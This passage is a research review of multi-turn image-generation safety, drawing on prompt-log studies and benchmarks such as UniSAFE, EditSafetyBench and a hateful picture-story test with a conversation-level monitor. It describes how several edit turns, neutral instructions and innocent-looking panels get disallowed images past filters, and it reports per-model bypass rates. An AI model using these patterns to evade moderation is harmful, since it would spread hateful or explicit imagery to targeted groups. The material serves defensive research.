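Unlike experiments, prompt logs show what people do when they choose their own tasks and how many attempts to make. In early 2023, people could use the image generator Midjourney by typing prompts into public channels on Discord, a chat platform. For *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected prompts from one channel for beginners over about five weeks. After cleaning, the dataset had 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users.

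The researchers divided the prompts into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one user's attempts at a single picture. Two consecutive prompts went into the same thread if they shared more than 30% of their combined vocabulary, or if one contained the other. This rule agreed well with the researchers' own sorting of 500 prompts.

Threads averaged 1.58 prompts. The main analysis of change over time uses only the 645 threads, or 0.6%, that reached ten. In these, prompts tended to grow longer and grammatically more complex. Users repeated more words and added more of what the researchers call "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which are popular but describe little. The prompts also became more predictable to a language model.

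Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations, which can both be true. Users may notice that the picture lacks a detail and add it to the prompt, which would explain the longer and more complex prompts. Or they may learn what kind of language gets good results from the model, which would better explain the magic words and the repetition. The researchers found some evidence for each but didn't measure their relative importance.

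When a user adds missing details, each prompt makes their aim clearer, so the latest request may be the most informative one a filter receives. If the user is instead learning which phrasing works best with the model, new prompts may reveal nothing more about the aim and may come to resemble everyone else's. If this second kind of learning is more common, a moderator would gain more from comparing the latest prompt with the earlier ones.

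The researchers also found that threads whose prompts grew longer had started with short prompts, while threads whose prompts grew shorter had started with long ones, and that both moved towards a similar length. They suggest that users may be converging on a range that works well. Part of this pattern would appear by chance, because sorting threads by whether the last prompt is longer than the first tends to put unusually short first prompts in one group and unusually long ones in the other. The trends across all 645 threads don't have this problem, since they follow the same threads from the first prompt to the tenth.

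Those trends are statistically clear but small. Users could ask for a larger version of a picture, which the researchers took as a sign that they liked it. Prompts for the enlarged pictures averaged 16.7 words, against 14.8 for the others. A classifier given only the prompt was right 58.2% of the time about whether the user had enlarged the picture, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The way the researchers built threads also limits what they could find. Under the overlap rule, a person who describes the same scene in entirely new words starts a new thread. A moderator who linked requests this way would lose track of users when they changed their wording the most. The researchers also removed prompts that had no matching picture, so requests that Midjourney blocked before generation would have been missing from the data.

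Account histories were longer than threads. About 4,000 users, or 13%, wrote more than ten prompts during the five weeks, but few wrote that many for one picture. In most cases, a system that used only the current thread would have had few prompts to assess. Using the whole account history would have added more, many of them for unrelated pictures.

### Who repeats prompts on CivitAI

CivitAI is a platform where people share open-source image models and the pictures they make with them. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) collected data on 6.5 million pictures that users posted there between October 2023 and April 2024. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) used this data to study how often people reuse a prompt word for word.

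They sorted 52,905 users into three groups. Consistent repeaters reused prompts in every month they were active, occasional repeaters did so in some months, and non-repeaters never did. The last column below follows from their counts:

| Group | Share of users | Share of distinct prompts | Distinct prompts per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent repeaters | 47.4% | 72.4% | 80 |
| Occasional repeaters | 13.4% | 24.4% | 95 |
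| Non-repeaters | 39.2% | 3.3% | 4 |

Users who repeated prompts and those who didn't differ in activity as well as habit. A typical non-repeater submitted so few prompts that they had little chance to repeat one, so the 39% of users who never did so don't necessarily prefer to experiment. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic report that repeats held steady at 40% to 50% of all submissions, but their monthly counts imply a rise from 40% in October to 55% in April.

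The main lesson for moderators is that repetition is normal. A rule that treated any repeated prompt as suspicious would flag about 61% of these users. A repeat on CivitAI also isn't necessarily a retry. The data contain only pictures that people chose to post, so someone who posted all ten pictures they made from one prompt would look like a heavy repeater, while someone who made fifty and posted only the best one would not.

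The wording of prompts across the platform also became more uniform. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic classed prompts as nearly identical if they had at least 16 of 20 words in common. Such prompts made up roughly 70% of submissions until January 2024 and more than 83% by April. Pony Diffusion XL, a new family of models that worked best with a standard set of quality tags, appeared in January. Combinations of these tags had been absent in the months before, but by February they appeared in almost 40% of prompts.

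Some of this trend was probably adaptation by existing users, who may well have switched to the new models and learned the tags. But newcomers who had never written prompts any other way would have produced the same trend.

### Why a platform can change when its users don't

The same difficulty applies to the growth of sexual content on CivitAI. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined more than 40 million pictures and found that the share rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% at the end of 2024. In the earlier Civiverse data, the share of pictures rated above PG-13 rose from 55.2% in October 2023 to 72.9% in April 2024.

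The arrival of people with different tastes could account for the entire rise in the share of pictures above PG-13, even if no individual moved from mild pictures to explicit ones. In October, users posted 405,920 pictures, 55.2% of them above PG-13. Suppose the same people kept posting that many each month, with the same share above PG-13. By April the monthly total had reached 1,853,760, so other people would have posted the remaining 1,447,840. If 77.9% of those pictures were above PG-13, the platform's overall share would be 72.9%, which is what De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found.

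Enough new people arrived that they could have raised the explicit share. The number of people posting in a month grew from 8,320 to 21,129 over this period, and about 12,000 of those who posted in April were new. Between 4,000 and 7,000 people a month stopped posting, at least for a time. If those who left had preferred milder pictures, their departure would also have raised the explicit share.

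Even with the same users, the share could rise because those who already made explicit pictures posted more of them, or because the tools changed. Pony Diffusion XL was particularly good at explicit content, so people whose tastes hadn't changed might have used it to make pictures that earlier models made badly. CivitAI also hosts adapters, small add-ons that specialize a model for a subject or style. Wagner and Cetinic found that about 15% of these adapters were designed to replicate a particular person. Users of such a platform can get a different result by changing the model, and a log of prompts alone would miss this form of adaptation.

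CivitAI assigns the ratings using automatic classifiers and human review. Wagner and Cetinic warn that such classifiers wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, and women outnumbered men by about six to one in a sample of the collection. The ratings also cover disturbing violence, so the 80% doesn't measure sexual content alone. These problems make the exact level uncertain, but they seem unlikely to explain a near doubling unless the rating methods or the subjects of the pictures changed a great deal.

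Wagner and Cetinic argue that the pattern is consistent with a self-reinforcing process, in which explicit pictures become normal on the platform and encourage more of the same. This process could change individual users, or it could work mostly by attracting some people and driving others away. The distinction matters little to someone worried about the platform's culture, but it is important for designing trajectory-aware moderation, because only changes within an account would appear in that account's history.

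A researcher could test this by following only the accounts that posted in a given month and comparing each person's early and late pictures. The Civiverse data include anonymized user names and dates, which De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic already used to count how many people stayed from one month to the next, about 4,000 at first and 6,000 by April. However, people who stay may differ from those who leave.

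### Refusals over weeks

None of these studies follows the same users through refusals over weeks. Jahani and colleagues leave long-term observation and studies of systems that remember the conversation to future research. They are interested in how people get more value from better models, but moderation needs the same kind of evidence.

The most useful measurement would be what users do after a refusal. Some presumably give up, some ask for something milder, and some keep the same aim but change the wording. A moderator would need to know how common each response is among people with harmless and harmful aims, and how the chance of passing the filter changes with each attempt. If harmless users who were blocked by mistake rephrase as persistently as the others, a run of refusals is weak evidence of harmful intent. If they mostly stop after one or two, a long run is much stronger evidence.

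Providers are in the best position to find out how users adapt, since they can link refusals to accounts. Outside researchers can sometimes observe public requests, such as the step-by-step edits on X that a later section covers, but they rarely have a service's private records of blocked requests. They could instead run an experiment with a real filter and sessions spread over several weeks, using harmless stand-ins as Wang and colleagues did.

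Even a provider's complete log would not always show what users did after a refusal. A person who stops sending prompts after three refusals may have lost interest, opened a second account or moved to a different service, and the log would look the same in each case.

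## Benchmarks comparing single requests with multi-turn editing

Benchmarks involve no users, so they avoid the problem of users disappearing from the logs. Researchers write a fixed set of requests, send it to several systems and count the harmful results. This can't show how people adapt, but it can show whether a system is more likely to produce the same forbidden picture over several turns than in response to one prompt. Some researchers try to get past filters over several turns, but they search for whatever works, so their results are a poor basis for a fair comparison.

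### One target, four kinds of request

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison. It tested 15 unified models, which can both interpret and produce text or pictures, on 6,802 cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are commercial systems, and the other 13 are open models that anyone can download and run.

The researchers began with the smallest element that would make a picture break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a target picture with that element in an otherwise ordinary scene, then wrote different ways of requesting the picture. Human experts removed cases that didn't fit the category of harm or couldn't plausibly lead to the target.

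As a harmless stand-in, suppose a service banned pictures of dogs wearing crowns. The four kinds of request would be:

- Single prompt: the user describes a dog wearing a crown.
- One edit: the user uploads a picture of a dog in a hat and asks for a change to the hat.
- Combination: the user uploads a picture of a dog and a picture of a crown and asks the system to merge them.
- Four turns: the user requests a picture of a dog and then makes three edits that end with the crown.

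Because the target stays the same, differences in results should come from the form of the request, not its subject. The total of 6,802 equals 781 picture targets with four versions each plus 1,226 text targets with three each, although an appendix lists 862 picture targets.

### Opposite results for commercial and open models

Three language models judged whether each final picture broke the benchmark's rules. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe outputs for every model that could handle both single prompts and four turns:

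| Model | Single prompt | One edit | Combination | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 | – | 53.9 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 |
| UniPic2.0 | 65.3 | 54.9 | – | 42.7 |
| UniLiP | 60.5 | 36.2 | – | 46.7 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 36.0 |
| SEED-X | 57.8 | 44.4 | – | 23.0 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
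| Nexus-Gen | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 |

Spreading the target over four turns raised the unsafe rate by 4.9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 9.9 for Gemini, but lowered it for all eight open models.

If the 781 cases are treated as a random sample, the margin of error is about 4.5 points for GPT-5's increase and 5 points for Gemini's. The true margins are probably somewhat smaller, because each target appears in both columns. Gemini's increase is therefore clear, while GPT-5's is only just distinguishable from chance. *SafeMT* (2025) also found more harmful responses in longer dialogues, but it tested models that take images as input and answer in text.

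The absolute rates depend heavily on the benchmark's rules, which count some horror imagery and unauthorized uses of copyrighted characters as unsafe. The rates can't be compared with the much lower ones OpenAI reported for Images 2.0, because the prompts and policies were different.

### Several turns or indirect wording?

The single prompt states the unsafe target openly, while each instruction in the four-turn version sounds innocent. A higher unsafe rate over four turns could therefore come from the wording rather than the number of turns.

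The one-edit version is a better comparison because its instruction also sounds innocent. GPT-5's unsafe rate rose from 29.0% with one edit to 31.3% with four turns, and Gemini's rose from 51.6% to 53.9%. Both increases are 2.3 points, well within the margin of error. Under one of the three judges, GPT-5 Nano, both systems had slightly lower unsafe rates with four turns than with one edit. Most of Gemini's increase over single prompts had already appeared with one edit.

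The selection of cases may also have exaggerated Gemini's increase. Gemini's image model made the starting pictures for the editing tasks, and the researchers discarded any case in which it refused, so the remaining cases had already passed one of Gemini's checks.

A cleaner experiment would vary wording and number of turns separately, requesting each target both openly and indirectly, in one turn and over four. Until someone runs it, the evidence that indirect wording makes moderation harder is stronger than the evidence that extra turns do.

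### Are the open models safer over four turns?

OmniGen2's fall from 55.8% to 17.4% does not appear to result from a safeguard, since none of the open models showed a working safety filter or refused a request. It would also be odd for a safeguard to allow more than half of the openly described targets but stop most of the disguised ones.

Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often fail to understand complicated instructions and produce arbitrary pictures, which tend to be harmless. Their evidence is that the most severe pictures made up a smaller share of the output from open models than from commercial ones in the combination and four-turn tasks, even after excluding refusals.

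Another measure, the self-awareness score, is meant to separate safety from failure to follow instructions. Each model judges whether its own output is unsafe, and the score is the share of cases in which it agrees with the external judge. Leading models scored around 60%, and GPT-5 scored low despite having the lowest average risk rating.

This score can't settle the question, because a model that botches a harmful picture and correctly labels the result safe gets the same credit as one trained to avoid the harm. The score also depends on how common unsafe outputs are. If OmniGen2 called every picture safe, it would agree with the judges on about 83% of the four-turn cases but only 44% of the single prompts.

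A more useful control would give the models harmless targets in the same four-turn format and measure how often they complete them. This matters because low completion rates can reflect limited ability. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), whose benchmark of picture stories is covered in the next section, attributes two older models' low completion rates on Chinese prompts largely to failure to render text.

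Editing ability may not fully explain the differences in unsafe rates. BAGEL and UniWorld-V1 scored almost the same on a general editing test, 3.20 and 3.26, but their four-turn unsafe rates were 60.2% and 36.0%. Still, if poor instruction-following is the main reason for the low rates, open models will probably become more dangerous over several turns as they improve, unless developers add safeguards.

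### Refusals by the system and by the model

Lee and colleagues counted blocks by the surrounding system separately from refusals by the model. For pictures, both commercial services refused only at the system level. For text, GPT-5's refusals came mostly from the model and Gemini's mostly from the system.

GPT-5 refused more often than Gemini on every task, and refusals accounted for most of GPT-5's harmless outcomes. Its lower rate of unsafe pictures therefore depended heavily on the checks around the model. An error doesn't show whether the service blocked the prompt or the finished picture, so the benchmark can't identify which check failed over four turns.

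The risk ratings score a refusal as 0, a harmless picture as 1, and an unsafe picture as 2 or 3. GPT-5's average ratings and unsafe rates together imply that it refused at least 48% of the single prompts but at most 43% of the combinations. Its filters apparently worked less well when the harm came from the relation between two pictures. For four turns, the same calculation puts the refusal rate between 34% and 66%, which is too wide a range to show whether refusals fell.

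### How reliable are the judges?

Lee and colleagues checked the three judges against three human annotators, who each rated up to 3,540 outputs. The average ratings from people and models had a linear correlation of 0.962 across only 20 combinations of system and task. The human averages varied widely, from 0.54 for one of GPT-5's text tasks to 2.14 for Qwen's single-prompt pictures, so the judges could rank the systems correctly and still misjudge many individual pictures.

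The human ratings rose between single prompts and four turns, from 0.92 to 1.03 for GPT-5 and from 1.42 to 1.77 for Gemini. However, an average rating can rise because a system refuses less, even if the extra pictures are harmless. On Gemini's combination task, for example, the judges' average rating was 1.62, against 1.32 for single prompts, although the unsafe rate was almost the same.

The judges agreed on the direction of the change for all ten models in the table, but their estimates of the unsafe rate itself differed widely. For SEED-X's four-turn pictures, the estimate was 2.2% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27.6% from Qwen2.5-VL and 39.0% from GPT-5 Nano. Estimates of the increase over four turns ranged from 2.8 to 6.8 percentage points for GPT-5 and from 8.7 to 11.6 for Gemini.

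An automated judge's decisions also depend on what information it has about the request. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared an automated judge with human experts on 229 edited pictures. The judge agreed with the experts on 93.0% of the pictures when it received a summary of the user's intent, and on 79.9% when it received only the picture. Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to subtle edits whose harm is hard to recognize without the request.

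Across the editing tests, the judge rated 36.0% of results unsafe when given the user's intent and 17.8% without it. A much larger judge rated 42.3% and 26.1% unsafe. Changing the judge changed the unsafe rate by 6 to 8 points, about as much as four turns did in UniSAFE. UniSAFE's judges received the instructions as context but had to base their decision on what the final picture showed, so they may have missed harm that depended on the user's purpose.

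### Unsafe pictures with neutral instructions

In an editing session, every turn after the first combines a picture with a new instruction. A service that is poor at judging the two together could have trouble even when the session's history is short. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the EditSafetyBench benchmark.

The benchmark pairs each of 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures, across 11 categories of risk, with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 pairs. Three instructions are neutral (such as improving the image quality), three are meant to make the picture safer, and three are openly unsafe. Because the instructions are the same for safe and unsafe pictures, a difference in refusals should come from the pictures.

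The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini. The table shows the percentage of requests that each refused:

| Instruction | Picture | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Make it safer | Safe | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Make it safer | Unsafe | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| Openly unsafe | Safe | 86.9 | 81.5 |
| Openly unsafe | Unsafe | 87.3 | 81.7 |

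Overall, Gemini refused 87.1% of the openly unsafe instructions and GPT refused 81.6%, and their refusal rates were almost the same for safe and unsafe pictures. When the instruction was neutral but the picture was unsafe, Gemini refused only 24.2% of requests and GPT refused 22.4%. Those figures overstate the effect of the pictures, because both systems also refused some neutral edits to safe pictures.

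This gap is between two inputs to the same request. EditSafetyBench sent each pair separately, so it provides no evidence about whether a service keeps track of earlier turns. It does suggest that if a service lets an unsafe picture through at one turn, it may fail to block that picture at the next turn when the instruction is neutral.

Sexual content was an exception to the weak response to pictures. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of sexual-content requests with safe pictures but only 14.8% with unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed 65.9% with safe pictures and 68.1% with unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest the difference arises because image classifiers for sexual content are older and better developed. Hateful or political meaning usually depends more on context, so it is harder to recognize from a picture alone.

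Alibaba's Qwen shows how much blocking a service can add to a model. The downloadable model allowed every request. The commercial API, built on the same model, returned errors for 11.8% of requests with unsafe pictures (61.9% of those with unsafe sexual pictures) and 1.7% of requests with safe ones. The researchers couldn't determine how the API produced these errors, but counted them as blocks.

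More refusals wouldn't always be better. Gemini and GPT each refused about a fifth of the requests to make unsafe pictures safer, including requests to blur or obscure sensitive details. Yang and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether a service should refuse to brighten an existing violent photograph. They measured only whether the services allowed each request, so an allowed edit could still have produced a harmless picture.

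Providers have also changed their systems since these tests. OpenAI's September card for Images 2.5 describes analyzing pictures and prompts together, which this benchmark suggests was missing or weak. EditSafetyBench would be a good way to test whether the combined analysis works, but its published results cover an older model.

### What scripted turns leave out

Unlike a script, real users can respond to a refusal by retrying, changing their wording or abandoning a plan that isn't working. In the copying experiment in the previous section, ordinary people improved within ten attempts. A test with four fixed turns therefore probably understates what a persistent user could achieve, though it may also overstate the danger from casual users, who rarely pursue one picture for that long.

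Comparing one prompt with a four-turn sequence also gives the multi-turn user more requests. GPT-5 produced the unsafe target for 26.4% of single prompts and 31.3% of four-turn sequences. If four attempts at the same single prompt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 71% (1 − 0.736⁴). Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a fair test should give both approaches the same number of requests.

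It is also unclear how much history UniSAFE gave the systems. Its general definition of multi-turn work includes all earlier inputs and outputs, but its formula for the four-turn task includes only the latest picture and the new instruction. Under that formula, a filter would not receive the earlier instructions. Researchers could test the value of history by sending the same final picture and instruction with and without the preceding conversation and comparing the refusals.

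These benchmarks would also need results for every turn. UniSAFE judges only the last picture, so it doesn't record whether an earlier one was already unsafe. In April, OpenAI counted the generator's violations and each filter's catches separately for single prompts. Doing the same at every turn would show whether the generator becomes less safe during a session or the filters become less effective.

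Recent image model cards from OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not compare safety results for single requests with those for multi-turn editing. OpenAI reports its safety results by prompt and category, with no separate result for multi-turn requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives no unsafe-output rate for either single requests or conversations.

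## A controlled test of conversation-level monitoring: hateful picture stories

The multi-turn tests in the previous section each ended in one picture that broke the rules, which an output filter could in principle recognize. In a picture story, the harm may not be visible in any single picture. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Ye Leng and colleagues, August 2026) measures how often image generators complete such stories, then tests a monitor that reads the whole conversation. It is probably the most direct test yet of trajectory-aware moderation for images.

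### A picture story from 1936

Leng and colleagues illustrate the harm with a Nazi children's book by Elvira Bauer, an 18-year-old art student. According to *Trust No Fox*, the German Propaganda Archive's annotated translation, around 100,000 copies were printed and many schools used the book.

One illustration has two pictures of the same office. In the first, a prosperous farmer and his wife consult a thin Jewish lawyer. In the second, the wall calendar has moved from August to June. The lawyer is now fat and smoking a cigar, while the farmer is gaunt and the couple's purse is empty. Together, the pictures imply that the lawyer grew rich by ruining his clients, though neither shows a theft. In the opposite order, they would show the couple recovering while their lawyer became poor.

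A good filter might object to either picture on its own because of the caricature. *The Discursive Construction of Antisemitism in Nazi Children's Books* (Green, 2023) describes the lawyer's hooked nose and thick lips, and the children's book prints a hostile poem close to the illustration. The stories in the 2026 experiment are meant to be harder to detect, because each panel is supposed to look ordinary.

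### From forum posts to test stories

The researchers collected 4,151 public posts from a political board on the anonymous forum 4chan over two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators agreed that 217 of these posts had at least two distinct parts and made a point that depended on how the parts related. They also agreed that 64 of the 217 were hateful or harmful towards a group. The researchers dropped nine that involved the sexual exploitation of children, which left 55 stories.

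Fifty of the stories target a social group, most often Black people (22 stories), East Asians (12) or Jewish people (9). The other five are dark distortions of children's tales. The researchers rewrote each story by hand as two to five prompts, one per panel. They made English and Chinese versions in three visual styles: photorealistic, Tintin comic and Tom and Jerry cartoon. The 330 resulting prompt sequences are called HatefulStoryPrompts.

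The researchers ran every sequence three times on each of five image generators from Google and OpenAI, for a total of 4,950 sessions. The generators kept the earlier prompts and pictures in their context. If a service refused a panel, the researchers sent the same prompt once more, and they counted the whole story as a failure if any panel was still missing. Human annotators then judged whether each completed story was hateful.

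### How often the generators completed the stories

All figures in this table are percentages, and the last three columns cover completed stories only:

| Generator | Stories not completed | Judged hateful | Hateful in English | Hateful in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 2.2 | 80.4 | 96.9 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 3 Image | 5.6 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 4.5 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.5 |
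| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.1 | 82.9 | 99.0 | 66.1 |
| GPT Image 2 | 6.2 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 |

The generators completed 4,717 of the 4,950 stories. With failures included, 79% to 94% of each generator's sessions ended in a complete hateful story.

The number of failures isn't an exact count of safety blocks, because some failures may have been technical errors and blocks that disappeared on the second attempt weren't counted. The study also doesn't report how often the generators failed to complete harmless stories. If they failed just as often on those, the blocks had little to do with the hateful meaning.

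Google's default settings may have contributed to the low failure rates. The researchers used the APIs without changing any safety settings. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filter for hate speech is off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives the same default but covers only text-generation models, so it is unclear whether the default applied to the image generators. Google's defaults can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's generators completed about as many stories as Google's.

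The annotators' labels seem fairly reliable, though less so than their raw agreement rate suggests. Two annotators agreed on 95.2% of the picture sets, and a third decided the rest. But about 92% of the completed stories were hateful, so two people who each marked 92% of them hateful at random would agree about 85% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 look safer than the newer generators, but only in Chinese. Refusals can't explain this, because the hateful rates cover only completed stories. Gemini 2.5 Image also failed to complete just 5 of its 495 Chinese stories, compared with 17 of 495 in English. Leng and colleagues examined the pictures and found that the two older generators often turned the Chinese text in signs, titles and speech bubbles into meaningless characters. Stories that depended on this text lost their hateful meaning, so the annotators marked them safe. The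 newer generators write legible Chinese, and their rates are about the same in both languages. The older generators' lower rates in Chinese were therefore due to weaker capability rather than better safeguards, which researchers also suspected of the open models in the previous section.

All five generators had the earlier prompts and pictures available when they drew the last panel, but still completed the stories. A safeguard therefore has to assess what the history means, not just keep it in the generator's context.

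### Detectors that received the whole story

To measure false alarms, the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart to every story, changing as little as possible. For example, a counterpart to the 1936 illustration might keep the office and the couple but have everyone look pleased in the second picture.

The researchers then used the three newer generators to build a test set called HatefulVisualStory. It contains 969 hateful sets of pictures and 990 harmless ones. For each combination of story, language, style and generator, they took the first run that was complete and judged hateful. Twenty-one combinations had no such run.

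Some detectors accept only one picture at a time, so the researchers joined the panels into one tall image. Other detectors received the panels separately and in order. The table gives recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) in percent:

| Detector | Joined: recall | Joined: FPR | Separate: recall | Separate: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66.7 | 3.1 | 67.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.5 | 1.1 | 48.9 | 0.6 |
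| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | – | 25.9 | 0.4 |
| Q16 | 34.9 | 8.1 | – | – |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 7.3 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | – | – | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

The first three are general-purpose language models that can interpret pictures, and the other four are dedicated safety tools. The best general model missed almost a third of the hateful stories, and the best safety tool missed almost two thirds.

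Leng and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to safeguards that assess each prompt or picture independently. But every detector in this test received the whole story, so independent assessment can't explain what the detectors missed. The researchers didn't run the detectors on one panel at a time for comparison, so the test doesn't show how much difference seeing the whole story makes.

Some of the safety tools had little chance of succeeding. OpenAI's guide to its moderation model lists hate as a text-only category, and pictures sent without text automatically get a hate score of 0. The stories the model caught must have triggered other categories, such as violence. The 7.3% is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model could recognize a hateful story.

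Llama Guard 4 has trouble even with single pictures. *SingGuard* (2026) tested several safety models on pictures without text and measured F1, which combines precision and recall in one score from 0 to 1. Llama Guard 4 scored well below 0.7 on most of the tests. LlavaGuard's results are better evidence that combinations are a special problem. It averaged 0.78 in the same tests and scored 0.66 on hateful memes, but it didn't catch any of the picture stories.

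The strength of the detector also matters, as Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, found in an independent test. They made sets of pictures that are harmless separately and harmful together, covering seven kinds of harm, including hate, self-harm and violence. The test contained 287 harmful sets and 287 harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 5.6% of the harmful sets and OpenAI's moderation model caught 16.4%. Larger general models did much better but raised more false alarms:

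| Detector | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1 | 32.8 |

These figures may overstate how well the three models perform, because Lv and colleagues used the same models, along with human reviewers, to label the sets. Even so, a judge that looks at finished pictures can probably do better than the 67.5% in the picture-story test, where Leng and colleagues tried only small general-purpose models.

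Joining the panels may also have put some safety tools at a disadvantage. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 75.6% to 58.5% when Lv and colleagues combined the pictures into one image. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, did about equally well with either format in the picture-story test.

### The monitor, turn by turn

The monitor that Leng and colleagues propose stands between the user and the generator. Each turn has four steps:

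1. The user submits a prompt.
2. The monitor adds the prompt to an ordered list of all the earlier ones in the session. If the user began by uploading a picture, the monitor keeps that picture with the list.
3. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reads all of this and decides whether it conveys hateful intent.
4. If the judge finds hateful intent, the monitor blocks the prompt and ends the session. Otherwise, the generator makes the next picture.

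This is a form of joint reading, which the theory section showed is necessary when the harm lies entirely in a combination. In the 1936 example, the judge should allow the first prompt, a couple visiting a thin lawyer, but intervene at the second, which makes the lawyer rich and the couple poor. The judge rereads all the earlier prompts at every turn, so it reads 15 prompts over a five-turn session (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5).

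The researchers used a separate judge because the image generators were unreliable at this task. In an appendix, they report asking Gemini 3.1 Image to classify 100 finished stories. It often made or edited a picture instead of answering, which they counted as an error. Its accuracy was 68%.

The study tested the prompt-only version of the monitor on 110 hateful sequences (55 stories in two languages) and 110 harmless counterparts. The monitor caught 107 of the hateful sequences, a recall of 97.3%, and wrongly stopped two harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.82%. The study reports a precision of 97.7%, but these counts give 107 out of 109, or 98.2%. The reported figure is probably a copying error, because it matches the accuracy, which is the share of all 220 decisions that were correct.

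In the second version, the user supplies the first picture and writes prompts for the rest. Tested on all of HatefulVisualStory, the monitor caught 92.6% of the hateful stories and raised no false alarms on the 990 harmless ones. The supplied pictures were apparently the opening panels of the generated stories, so the image services had already allowed them. The test doesn't show how the monitor would handle an upload that a service would have refused to generate.

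The false-positive rates are less certain than the number of test cases suggests, because the 110 harmless sequences are 55 stories in two translations, and the 990 harmless picture sets are the same 55 stories in 18 versions each. Even if the 110 sequences were independent, two false alarms would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 6.4%. For the picture sets, which produced no false alarms, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence would be about 0.3% with 990 independent cases and about 5% with 55. The appropriate limit is somewhere in between, depending on how differently the judge responds to versions of the same story.

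The study doesn't report the turn at which the monitor stopped each session, which would help show how much the history contributed. If the monitor stopped a story at the first prompt, it can't have relied on earlier ones. If it stopped the story only at the last prompt, the user already had the other panels and might be able to add the missing one elsewhere.

### Checking finished stories

A social network that receives a finished comic usually has no record of the prompts behind it, so Leng and colleagues also tested two methods that use only the pictures.

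The first, describe-then-judge, has Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describe the story in writing before deciding whether it is hateful. This makes the model state how the panels are related. With the panels joined, the false-positive rate fell from 3.1% to 0.3% and recall rose from 66.7% to 80.2%, which still left about one hateful story in five undetected. With separate panels, the false-positive rate fell from 0.2% to zero and recall rose from 67.5% to 76.6%.

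The second method is to train a small model for the task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 hateful and 200 harmless picture sets, each with a written explanation of the correct answer. Fine-tuning raised its recall from 25.9% to 78.9%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 0.4% to 5.9%. Compared with describe-then-judge on separate panels, it found about 22 more of the 969 hateful stories and wrongly flagged about 58 more of the 990 harmless ones. Which method is preferable depends on what happens after a flag, because the extra false alarms would matter less if a person reviewed each case than if the platform removed the comic automatically.

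The training pictures came from 30 of the 55 stories. The test used different pictures, but many of them told the same stories, so the model could have learned to recognize particular plots. On the other 25 stories, which an appendix reports separately, recall was 76.7% and the false-positive rate was 7.1%.

Those figures are close to the overall results partly because the overall results include the same 25 stories. If every story had about the same number of picture sets, recall on the 30 familiar stories was about 81% and the false-positive rate was about 5%. The model therefore did somewhat worse on unfamiliar stories, but most of what it had learned carried over. This is encouraging, although all 55 stories came from the same forum in the same two weeks and were adapted by the same team. A story from a different country or political movement might be harder.

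Lv and colleagues also fine-tuned a newer Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 2,294 picture sets, which raised its recall from 45.0% to 92.0% and its false-positive rate from 3.8% to 9.8%. Neither team gave its model any additional context during the test. Much of the original models' weakness was therefore a lack of skill at interpreting pictures together, which training can reduce.

### Does the monitor's advantage come from the history?

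Leng and colleagues conclude that following the accumulated context is a dependable way to find hateful intent spread over several turns. The monitor's recall was certainly much higher than that of the picture detectors. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the judge in all of the following tests, which makes it possible to compare what it received:

| What the judge received | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
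|---|---|---|
| All panels, joined | 66.7 | 3.1 |
| All panels, separate | 67.5 | 0.2 |
| All panels, separate, with a description first | 76.6 | 0.0 |
| All panels, joined, with a description first | 80.2 | 0.3 |
| First panel and all later prompts | 92.6 | 0.0 |
| All prompts | 97.3 | 1.8 |

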